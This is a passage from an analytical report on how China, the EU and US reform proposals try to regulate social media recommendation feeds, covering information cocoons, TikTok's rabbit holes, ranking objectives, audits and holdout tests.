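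Douyin later added an interactive demonstration that teaches people how the system works. Visitors drag a slider for random variation and watch a list of recommendations become more diverse. By then the site had received more than two million visits in under a year, according to Huanqiu's (环球网) *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*. Feng puts Douyin's audience at more than 600 million people a day, so that is about one visit for every 300 daily users.

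Other changes gave users more control over their recommendations. Douyin added a tool that shows users what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping app, added a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. At the Nanning forum, a Tencent vice president listed an easier way to switch off personalization, a "not interested" option, custom categories and an overall assessment of content diversity. The published account includes no results from that assessment.

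Kuaishou's co-founder Yang Yuanxi told the forum that the company had been building a "positive energy matrix" around mainstream media and government accounts and adjusting its algorithms to widen their reach. Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that media outlets can label their posts as, for example, original reporting, official responses or "warm" stories, and that Weibo uses the labels to give original content extra weight in recommendations. Weibo also helps more "positive energy" topics reach its hot-search list, he said.

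### The results of May 2025 and after

The CAC announced the campaign's results on May 22, 2025. According to *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (Dou, 2025), the agency praised the new tools at Douyin and Xiaohongshu and said that Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had improved features for user choice, diversity and transparency. But an official conceded that some features were ineffective, much recommended content was of low quality, and feeds still fell short of public expectations. The agency promised regular inspections.

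In August the Beijing city regulator ordered major platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. The first batch included Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, the delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). The regulator collected the statements on its WeChat account, which makes them easier to find and compare. The order's requirements are much the same as those in Article 16 of the 2022 Provisions.

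No regulator or company appears to have published before-and-after figures on the diversity of users' feeds. The campaign's results consist of new features and promises. The closest thing to a measured change is Wang Gaofei's statement that the number of media-hosted topics in the top ten of Weibo's hot-search list grew by 90 percent in the second half of 2024 compared with the previous period. That figure measures the reach of favored sources, not variety. It also mostly covers the months before the campaign, and some of those topics might have trended without a media host.

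Comparing feeds before and after the campaign would not have isolated its effect either. Cai notes that the CAC began a separate month-long clean-up for the Spring Festival on January 19, 2025, with extra checks on recommendation, and people probably watch different things over the holiday anyway. A holdout would have avoided this problem. Content coverage, the indicator of breadth in the voluntary 2025 industry standard, could miss cocoons entirely. A system would have full coverage even if each of a million users saw only one subject, as long as together they saw every subject.

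Later Chinese accounts suggest that the tools have had little effect. Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie (王艳丽 and 张利洁, 2026), in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, write that most platforms bury the tools deep in the settings menu and almost never promote them, and that use is very low. Even when people find a tool, the feed soon narrows again unless they respond strongly to the new material. One would expect this from software trained on engagement, because it treats scrolling past unfamiliar videos as a sign that the user prefers familiar ones. Wang and Zhang, who work at a state institute for popular science, give no usage data. They call for independent tests of how easy the tools are to find and use, with published rankings, but such tests would not measure what appears in the feed.

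Public concern persists. In a survey quoted in the *China Education Daily* column *青年说* (中国教育报, 2026), 92.8 percent of young respondents felt troubled by algorithms "controlling" them. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the survey can't show whether the campaign helped. A commentary titled *健全网络生态治理长效机制*, published on December 5, 2026, on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* (求是网), still listed cocoons reinforced by recommendation among the internet's unsolved problems.

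### The same method for deliveries and prices

In January 2026 Chinese authorities issued a trial "negative list" of algorithmic practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. These algorithms assign orders, estimate delivery times and set prices rather than select content, so the results are not evidence about information cocoons. Companies followed the familiar method of inspecting themselves, making corrections and announcing improvements. In May the CAC reported 63 measures and 139 commitments by 14 platforms, according to TechNode.

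Such totals count a trivial measure the same as an important one. The CAC acknowledged that some companies were correcting problems selectively or waiting for competitors to act first (Xinhua, *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms*, 2026).

Some promises in these industries are easy to check. In November 2026 Yicai reported that 18 platforms had signed agreements on labor rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers, in talks led by the national trade union federation. Meituan and Taobao's delivery service had stopped fining riders for late deliveries, and the freight platform Huolala promised to lower its overall commission to about 9 percent. A driver can compare that number with the deductions from each job. A platform could make a similar promise about feeds by limiting how much of a user's feed a single topic can fill, unless the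 user asks for more.

### Feeds for minors

Rules for minors restrict recommendation further. Measures in force since March 1, 2026 define a class of legal but potentially harmful content, such as material likely to make minors imitate unsafe behavior or develop extreme emotions. Platforms must keep it out of pop-ups, the first screen and other prominent positions. Services that use algorithmic recommendation must also have technical safeguards against showing it to minors at all, according to Chen's *The CAC Introduces New Online Safety Rules For The Protection Of Minors*. Inspectors can test these safeguards with accounts registered to minors, if they and the platform agree on which videos belong to the class.

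A draft that the CAC published on September 18, 2026 would go further. It is a draft State Council regulation, although English-language state media call it a set of guidelines. Under its 25 articles, as summarized in *Legal Daily*'s (法治日报, 2026) *国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定公开征求意见*, children under 16 could use video, social media and most livestreaming services only through a "minor mode", and providers could not use algorithmic models that induce minors to become emotionally dependent, addicted or prone to overspending. Parents and children now mostly decide whether to turn the mode on. Companies would also have to file their minor modes with the authorities, who would verify them every year, and could lose their licenses for serious violations, according to 央视新闻's *未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026). The comment period closed on October 17.

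The draft encourages platforms to build dedicated pools of "positive" and "healthy" content for minors. Such a pool changes which items can be recommended, but not necessarily how they are ranked. A platform could fill it with science clips and cartoons and still rank them by expected watch time, so preventing addictive ranking would depend on the separate ban on addictive models. Like Article 8 of the 2022 Provisions, that ban would need a working definition of addiction before anyone could test compliance.

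### Variety and favored content

Many Western regulators and reformers also want less repetition, less compulsive use and more control for users. The European Union's case against TikTok, for example, concerns "rabbit holes" and addictive design. A European official could adopt most of the checklist's items on tags and switches with few changes.

The same authorities also want platforms to promote approved material. In December 2026 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文), wrote in *Qiushi* that regulators should guide platforms to do more to spread positive energy. The *Qiushi* website's commentary four days later warned about cocoons and also called for embedding mainstream values in recommendation algorithms.

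The same change to a feed can serve both aims. Suppose one user sees only football and another sees only cooking, so each feed has a variety score of zero. If the platform replaces 20 of every 100 videos in both feeds with the same 20 official news items, each score rises to 0.32, whether or not either user sees a new opinion. Each feed is more varied, but the two feeds now share a fifth of their content, all of it from one source. A regulator worried about cocoons and a propaganda official could both count this as success.

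An argument for widening users' feeds can easily become an argument for steering users toward a state goal, as it does with marriage. In a *People's Daily* interview, *别让算法“锁”住青年婚育观* (人民日报, 2026), Fang Zengquan of Beijing Normal University says that recommendation can trap young people among others who share their fear of marriage. Fang wants platforms to push less one-sided, polarizing content, which many Western critics of feeds would also support. But Fang also wants official guidelines for "positive" content about marriage, extra reach for creators who promote equal and less materialistic relationships, and the removal of posts that stir up conflict between men and women. The government wants to encourage marriage and births, so a platform that followed this advice would both widen some users' feeds and steer those users toward a state goal.

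The aims sometimes conflict. In June 2026 major platforms adopted a pact, under the CAC's guidance, to protect companies and entrepreneurs from false and abusive posts. The pact, reproduced in IT Home's (IT之家, 2026) *网信办发布《公约》*, bars platforms from recommending independent accounts that compile negative information about companies, industries or entrepreneurs, with no exception for true information. A reader interested in a company's safety record would be less likely to come across such an account, even if every tag and switch on the checklist worked.

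## The European Union's case against TikTok's feed

The EU's main law on online platforms, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), makes companies responsible for identifying and reducing the harm their recommender systems may cause. It does not tell platforms what kind of content to favor, as Chinese regulators do with "positive energy". The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

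### How the Act reaches ranking

Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the "main parameters" of its recommender, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing them. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. A company could probably comply by writing that viewing time counts for more than likes, without publishing the weights. The article therefore requires some disclosure about the ranking objective but does not restrict which objective a platform chooses.

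Articles 34 and 35, which apply only to the very large services, go further. At least once a year, a company must assess the systemic risks of its service, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and consider how the design of its recommender influences those risks. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, which may include testing and adapting the recommender. The company chooses the remedy, such as changing a weight, capping repetition or adding a user control, and regulators would judge the choice by whether the risk fell.

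Under Article 37, very large platforms must pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. An auditor can easily confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment on time, but it is much harder to judge whether the measures in it are effective when neither the law nor the company has said how much risk is acceptable.

Article 38 requires platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. Like China's off-switch rule, it does not specify what users see instead. Platforms can leave the ordinary feed unchanged for everyone who does not choose the alternative.

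Under Article 40, regulators can obtain the data they need to check compliance and can require a company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. In principle, this lets outsiders study what real users see instead of relying on scripted accounts, but access has been contentious. In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data.

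### The charges of 2026

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024, according to IT-Online. One part, on advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from the company. The parts about the feed remain open.

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission considers the screen-time tools weak because users can easily dismiss them, and the parental controls weak because they take time and skill to use. Its evidence included TikTok's risk assessments and internal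 data, scientific research and interviews with experts on behavioral addiction. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

A TikTok spokesperson called those findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission issued further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors.

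The findings of November 6, 2026 deal with ranking itself, specifically "rabbit holes", in which a feed draws users into an ever narrower stream of similar content. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the For You feed recommends, and this can harm mental health when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers minors and vulnerable adults to be most at risk.

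Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the European Commission's press release in full. The Commission charges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them are ineffective. The Commission accepts that TikTok tries to diversify recommendations but finds that similar content still appears too often. It also finds that tapping "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's choice to see less of something.

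*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports the evidence that officials described to journalists. The officials had obtained internal documents and data and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One such video may look harmless, but officials argued that hundreds or thousands in a row damage people's well-being. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

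TikTok denies the charges. It called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. The company said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the controls work, which experiments can settle.

Preliminary findings are charges, not a decision. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. As of early December 2026, it had announced no decision on the feed. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance does not publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The amount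 would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. According to the Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters report, any fine is expected in 2027.

### What would prove compliance

The Commission's criticisms and proposed changes concern several levels. The last column of this table lists evidence TikTok could offer for each, though the Commission has not prescribed these tests.

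| What the Commission wants | Level | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using viewing time to recommend videos | Ranking objective | Code, weights and training records |
| Rely more on explicit preferences | Ranking objective | How far a stated preference moves videos up or down |
| Make controls easier to find and use | User control | Trials with users, and their feeds afterward |
| Recommend similar content less often | Exposure | Repetition in a large sample of feeds |
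| Protect mental health | Outcome | Surveys of randomly assigned groups |

The most specific request, to stop using viewing time, concerns the ranking objective. TikTok's weights are not public, so an invented formula has to serve as an illustration:

score = predicted seconds watched + 50 × chance of a like − penalty for "not interested"

Suppose a user tends to watch sad videos to the end but has tapped "not interested" on several. For the next sad video, the software predicts 40 seconds of viewing and a 10 percent chance of a like, and it subtracts 10 points for the "not interested" taps. The video scores 40 + 5 − 10, or 35. A comedy clip with 25 predicted seconds, an 8 percent chance of a like and no penalty scores 29. The sad video ranks higher despite the user's request, which is the problem the Commission describes. If viewing time is left out of the score, the sad video gets −5 and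 the comedy clip gets 4, so the comedy clip ranks higher.

Another user has the same viewing habits but has never pressed the button. With viewing time excluded from the score, the sad video scores 5 for this user and the comedy clip scores 4, so the sad video still comes first. Likes alone can sustain a rabbit hole, although perhaps a slower one. The Commission mentions both watching and liking in its description of the algorithm.

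An order to drop viewing time would also need to define carefully what TikTok must drop. TikTok could stop predicting how many seconds a user will watch and instead predict whether the user will finish the video, which is nearly the same thing. It could also remove viewing time from the score but still use past viewing to predict likes, so the feed would keep learning from what a user had lingered over. An inspector would have to check what goes into the predictions as well as how they are weighted in the score.

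Learning only from active responses would hurt the company, and perhaps users. Every video produces a viewing time, but people on TikTok actively engage with only a little over 5 percent of recommended videos, according to Narayanan's figure given earlier. The recommender would therefore have roughly one-twentieth as many observations and would adapt to a new user more slowly. That would make the service worse for someone who likes woodworking, but much of the purpose of the change is to slow adaptation for someone who has started to watch videos about self-harm.

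Following users' explicit preferences can also harm them. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos. A feed that followed the request would meet the Commission's demand about the ranking objective but cause the harm the demand is meant to prevent.

### A missing threshold

A regulator could instead judge TikTok by what its users see and leave the formula to the company. The Commission's complaint that diversification does not "sufficiently" reduce repetition suggests this approach. But neither its notice nor the published accounts of the findings give a number for what would be sufficient.

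TikTok has not supplied one either. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok recognizes the danger of what it calls "Concentrated Content". The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that avoid serving a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. In the assessment, TikTok does not disclose how much repetition the models allow, only that it adjusts this amount based on the latest information.

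TikTok rates the risk in this area as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Isola points out that these ratings cover a whole category of engagement risks, so nobody can tell how much of the risk comes from the recommender. The evidence for the lower rating includes removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removal figures cannot show whether it works. Isola also objects that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, which does not show whether the tools work.

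An exposure standard would need to measure something other than the average, because an average can hide what happens to the users the rule is meant to protect. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users are in a rabbit hole where 60 percent of their videos concern sadness or body image, and the share for everyone else is 1 percent. The average is then 1.59 percent. If the platform halves the share for the other 99,000 users only, the average falls by almost a third, to about 1.1 percent. TikTok could report this as a large improvement even though the 1,000 users in the rabbit hole saw no change.

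A better measure would count the people above a limit:

rabbit-hole rate = users whose share of sensitive videos exceeds the limit ÷ all users

The limit might be 20 percent of any 200 consecutive videos. In the example, the rate is 1 percent both before and after the change, so the failure is visible. Spacing the sad videos farther apart would not lower this rate, just as alternating football with cooking did not change the variety score in the earlier example. Regulators would still have to choose the limit and justify it with research on repeated exposure.

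Someone must also decide which videos are sensitive. A cooking video and a "what I eat in a day" video can look very similar, and a video about depression may help one viewer and hurt another. The Digital Services Act doesn't specify content for platforms to promote, but regulators cannot enforce it against rabbit holes without some list of themes that become harmful when shown repeatedly. This weakens the contrast with China, but the Commission isn't asking TikTok to remove these videos or replace them with approved ones, and users who want them can still find them. A limit on repetition of any theme would avoid judgments about harm, but it would also disrupt the feeds of football fans who are happy with them, and the company could still evade it by changing how it divides videos into topics.

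An outcome standard would be closest to the Commission's stated concern, mental health. But the alleged breach is a failure to assess and reduce a risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made any particular person ill. TikTok could answer the charge of failing to assess the risk with a much better risk assessment, but answering the charge of failing to reduce it requires measures that work.

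TikTok may already have some of the evidence. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which said the company had kept about 10 percent of its users as a control group, or holdout, that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok kept records of what both groups saw, it could calculate how much the changes reduced repetition. Surveys of both groups could have shown whether people who received the changes felt better.

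According to the same report, the control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of content related to sadness and suicide. A holdout test cannot show whether the withheld changes would have saved any one person. But once a company has good reason to think that a safeguard protects vulnerable users, withholding it for months is hard to defend. A staggered rollout, in which everyone gets the safeguard within a few weeks but in random order, would still measure its immediate effect on exposure, though it would reveal much less about slow changes in mental health.

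### What outside audits can establish

Outsiders have mostly studied TikTok with sock-puppet audits. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) summarizes research by Amnesty International, which found that in less than an hour a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its rules and user tools.

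In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of this process by running automated accounts with different interests on the For You feed. The feed strongly amplified content that matched each account's interest, typically within the first 200 videos. The effect varied in strength by subject, and as it grew, the accounts encountered fewer new hashtags. At 18 seconds a video, 200 videos take an hour, so the result is broadly consistent with Amnesty's.

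Like other scripted tests, these audits do not show how many people behave as the accounts did. A teenager who watches several sad videos may also watch dance clips and send jokes to friends. Audits that looked for partisan lean in TikTok's American feed used similar methods and have the same limit.

An audit of this kind could settle much of the dispute over TikTok's controls. According to Martin, the Commission found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. To check this, an auditor could train 90 accounts on the same theme and divide them randomly into three groups. One group would tap "not interested" on every video about the theme, another would refresh the feed, and the third would do neither. The auditor could compare the groups after 50 videos and again after 500 to tell whether a control never works or its effect fades.

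The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos, because videos in the same feed resemble one another. Statisticians use this approximation:

effective sample = total videos ÷ (1 + (videos per account − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how much more alike videos in one account's feed are than videos from different accounts. If it is 0.2, then 20,000 videos from 100 accounts, with 200 videos each, carry about as much information as 490 independent videos. If they come from 1,000 accounts with 20 videos each, they carry about as much as 4,170. But 20 videos are too few to observe a process that can take 200, so a convincing audit needs many accounts that each run for a long time. Officials have kept their testing methods secret, and the figure of 20,000 videos does not by itself show how precise the Commission's estimates are.

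Reliability over time is a more serious problem. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok. They had to adjust the methods because the platform and its content had changed and the original studies had shortcomings. Their own experiments showed that findings from one-time audits often hold only briefly. The earlier audits may have been accurate when researchers ran them, but an audit from 2023 is weak evidence about the feed in 2026, and a clean result just before a decision would not show that TikTok was still complying a year later. The Commission's request that TikTok test its algorithm regularly therefore makes sense.

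Repeating the same test is not enough to show that TikTok has changed its ranking, because the supply of videos also changes. Suppose that weight-loss videos make up 30 percent of the feed in accounts trained to watch them and 3 percent in fresh accounts. A year later, after a trend has died down, the shares are 15 percent and 1.5 percent. Exposure has halved, which is good for users. But the share is still ten times as high for anyone who shows an interest, so the next trend could raise exposure to its old level. An auditor who tested only the trained accounts would credit TikTok with a change in ranking that the figures do not support.

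The Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for its tests. This is reasonable, since a company that knew a test's script could treat accounts that followed it differently from others. But the secrecy also prevents independent researchers from repeating the work, and the failed replications show why the work needs repeating. The Commission could publish the full method of a completed test and keep only the next test's method secret.

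### Toward a fixed rule

Dittmer argues that the Act's great weakness is its reliance on companies' own reports, which leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards and would require companies to show with specific evidence that they meet them. Feeds would be based on preferences that users expressly state, and infinite scroll and autoplay would end. Such rules would make compliance much easier to check. But the present duty covers harms and designs that lawmakers did not foresee, and it can apply to services that rank in very different ways. The Commission is already investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

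The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would add a more specific rule for children, prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to them. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. It would be the EU's most direct restriction on a ranking objective, but its effect would depend heavily on the word "solely". A platform that also used survey answers would no longer be relying solely on engagement, even if it gave them too little weight to change the order of posts, as in the worked example near the start. To have a reliable effect, the rule would need to set a minimum influence for the other signals or require a test of whether they change what children see.

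## Proposals to optimize for long-term user value

A ban on ranking solely by engagement, such as the KIDS Act would introduce for children in the EU, leaves open what platforms should maximize instead. The most detailed answer is *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of guidelines by researchers, technologists and policy experts brought together by the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University. *Better Feeds* argues that platforms should find out what people prefer or aspire to over the long term and optimize for that. The institute published a toolkit of model clauses for legislators in August 2025 and a complete model bill that November.

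### What the model bill requires

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) defines long-term user value as outcomes that match a user's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", as the user has expressed them to the platform. Survey answers, predictions of survey answers, settings, search queries and explicit ratings count as such expressions, but clicks, comments, viewing time, likes and dislikes do not. The definition contains no outside standard of health or happiness, so under the bill a feed serves a user well even if the user loses sleep over the app, as long as the user consistently tells the platform that the videos are worth the time.

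The proposal would require any recommender that uses personal data to maximize "one or more" metrics of long-term user value by default. This would regulate the ranking objective directly. It goes further than the institute's original advice for the United States, which was only that adults be able to choose such a feed. The institute had at first recommended the universal default for other countries, where the law might allow stricter rules.

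A regulator could use an experiment to test whether a platform maximizes its own metric of long-term user value. If the platform doubles the weight on predicted survey answers for a random group of users and the metric rises, the default ranking was not maximizing it. A bigger loophole is that the platform chooses the metric.

Platforms would also have to list their recommenders, describe each input and sort the weights into four equal-sized groups by their importance to the result. This would disclose less than X did when it published its weights. With eight weights, each group would contain two, so a company could raise its largest weight from 20 to 200 without changing the disclosure.

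Companies may reveal more if they must publish, each year, the goals and metrics they use to judge the teams that design their recommenders. A platform may track thousands of metrics, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, and publishing all of them would not show which ones matter. If a team's only targets are time spent and daily visits, outsiders can guess that it will favor those over user satisfaction when they conflict.

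For minors, the default must maximize value metrics "applicable to minors". If a platform knows too little about what a minor values, the toolkit requires it to provide a feed that does not use the minor's personal data. The model bill lacks this fallback, which matters for new accounts because their users have not yet answered any surveys.

State attorneys general could enforce the bill, and users could sue for at least $5,000 per violation. A violation affecting a million users could cost a company $5 billion, which would give companies a strong reason to contest the bill's definitions. An Illinois bill, the *Better Social Media Feeds Act*, includes the long-term-value default and long-term assessments, and would take effect on January 1, 2027. Another state bill, HB 171, has rules on transparency and user choice, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that it lacks the value-based defaults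 and the holdouts.

### How a year-long holdout would work

The model bill would require each platform to keep at least one group of users, called a holdout, on an old design for at least 12 months, and to use such holdouts to assess all changes to its recommenders. Every year the platform would publish its value metrics, with aggregate results for the holdout and for everyone else. The platform would run the test itself, under rules written by the attorney general, and would pay an independent auditor to check it annually.

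Suppose a video app picks 1 percent of its users at random on January 1 as a holdout group and freezes the design of their feed. Its engineers keep changing weights and adding signals for everyone else. In December the company asks random samples of both groups whether their time on the app was well spent. In the holdout group 70 percent say yes, compared with 68 percent of the other users. The other users also watch 5 percent longer. The year's changes have therefore increased use while making the app slightly worse in users' own judgment. With 10,000 answers from each group, the margin of error on the two-point gap is about 1.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

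Platforms already run holdouts, and some of the results show why their length matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from leaks, publications and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Facebook once removed many of the quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by the third month it had recovered and begun to exceed the holdout's. The usual test of one or two weeks would have led either company to the wrong conclusion about its long-run interests.

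The bill leaves some serious problems to the attorney general's rules. It does not require random assignment, without which the two groups might differ from the start. It also does not address users who quit. If 700 of the 1,000 users in each group are satisfied and the new design drives away 100 of the dissatisfied ones, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 70 to 78 percent, although nobody has become happier. The company would need to follow up with everyone it assigned, including people who left, or at least publish the number of departures with the survey results.

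A holdout also measures only the effect of changes to the feed. A company that has ranked by watch time for ten years and continues to do so could publish nearly identical figures for the holdout group and for other users. To find out whether a feed built for long-term value is better, the company would have to give that feed to one random group and engagement ranking to another.

The attorney general could exempt changes that prevent direct and immediate harm, which would help avoid a repeat of TikTok's reported decision to withhold safeguards from a tenth of its users. But the exemption covers only changes that do not increase engagement or revenue. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos eventually increased watch time, so a safeguard that users liked could fall outside the exemption.

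### Turning survey answers into a ranking objective

The non-engagement signals that Cunningham and colleagues review include surveys about individual posts, quality scores and user controls.

To create a survey signal, a platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" about a small sample of posts. Engineers then train a model to predict how everybody else would answer, and they add the prediction to the weighted sum, like the "worth my time" column in the example near the start. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

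The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect. If both follow a bell curve, a model this accurate picks the better of two random posts about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But small advantages can add up over thousands of posts. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent.

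The models that predict survey answers also use past engagement, so viewing time could still shape the feed under the model bill, as it could if TikTok removed viewing time only from its score. Using engagement this way is reasonable if the surveys are good, but if they are poor, the new objective may differ little from the old one.

A quality score is the same for every viewer, and is assigned by paid raters, software or fixed rules. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Cunningham and colleagues consider post surveys and better quality scores the most promising near-term options. Under the model bill, a rater's score would not count as evidence of what a user values, but a platform could still use it in ranking if it helped raise a metric that does count.

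User controls are more direct, but on most platforms no more than a few percent of users use the ones that affect ranking. Even this sparse feedback can help. Facebook used clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised the survey measure of whether posts were worth users' time by 3.3 percent and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent.

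### What Twitter users said they wanted

The case for these signals depends on people wanting something different from what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once, and received 1,730 completed surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

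The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much chronological feeds varied from one user to another.

| Measure | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Authors' hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
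| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement feed to the chronological one, which counts against replacing engagement ranking with chronological order. For political content, they preferred the chronological feed. Engagement ranking had selected angrier political tweets, which people said they wanted less.

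Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of about twenty. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger and partisanship than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the scoring removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. The feed also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

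A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore make politics more comfortable without making it less divided. The researchers partly remedied this by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those that weren't hostile toward the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side. It suggests that a platform can combine users' wishes with a social goal, although someone other than the user chooses that goal.

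The analysis of the third feed was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected by engagement ranking, so civil posts from political opponents may simply have been scarce. The feed also relied on people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to use predicted answers for nearly every post. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study recorded their reactions to single tweets at one moment, so it cannot show whether their attitudes would change after months with a different feed, or how creators would respond to one.

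### Ranking by chosen values

A survey answer shows that someone wants a post but not why. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues made the reasons explicit by using 19 basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, with similar values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A language model rated every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user gave each value a weight from −1 to 1. Like X, the researchers scored each post with a weighted sum, but they used these ratings instead of predicted actions. The reordered X feeds bore almost no relation to X's own ranking.

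The model's ratings were about as reliable as human ones. On 4,562 posts that people had already labeled, the model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while each person's ratings differed from the average of the other people's by 1.07.

No such check exists for the weights. Suppose one post celebrates a village's harvest ritual and scores 5 for tradition and 0 for independent thought. Another, about leaving one's parents' religion, has the reverse scores. The ritual post ranks first for a user who gives weight only to tradition and second for a user who gives weight only to independent thought. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they produce a tie, and this system leaves tied posts in the order X gave them, which is based on engagement.

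Participants in the experiments set the weights themselves. Among 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the values they had reported in a questionnaire. Some found so many choices overwhelming. On a real platform, most people would probably never open the sliders, so the company or government that set the defaults would in effect choose values for them. A state could use the same software to promote something close to China's "mainstream values" by setting tradition and lawfulness high by default. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognize the danger that governments or platforms could impose values in this way.

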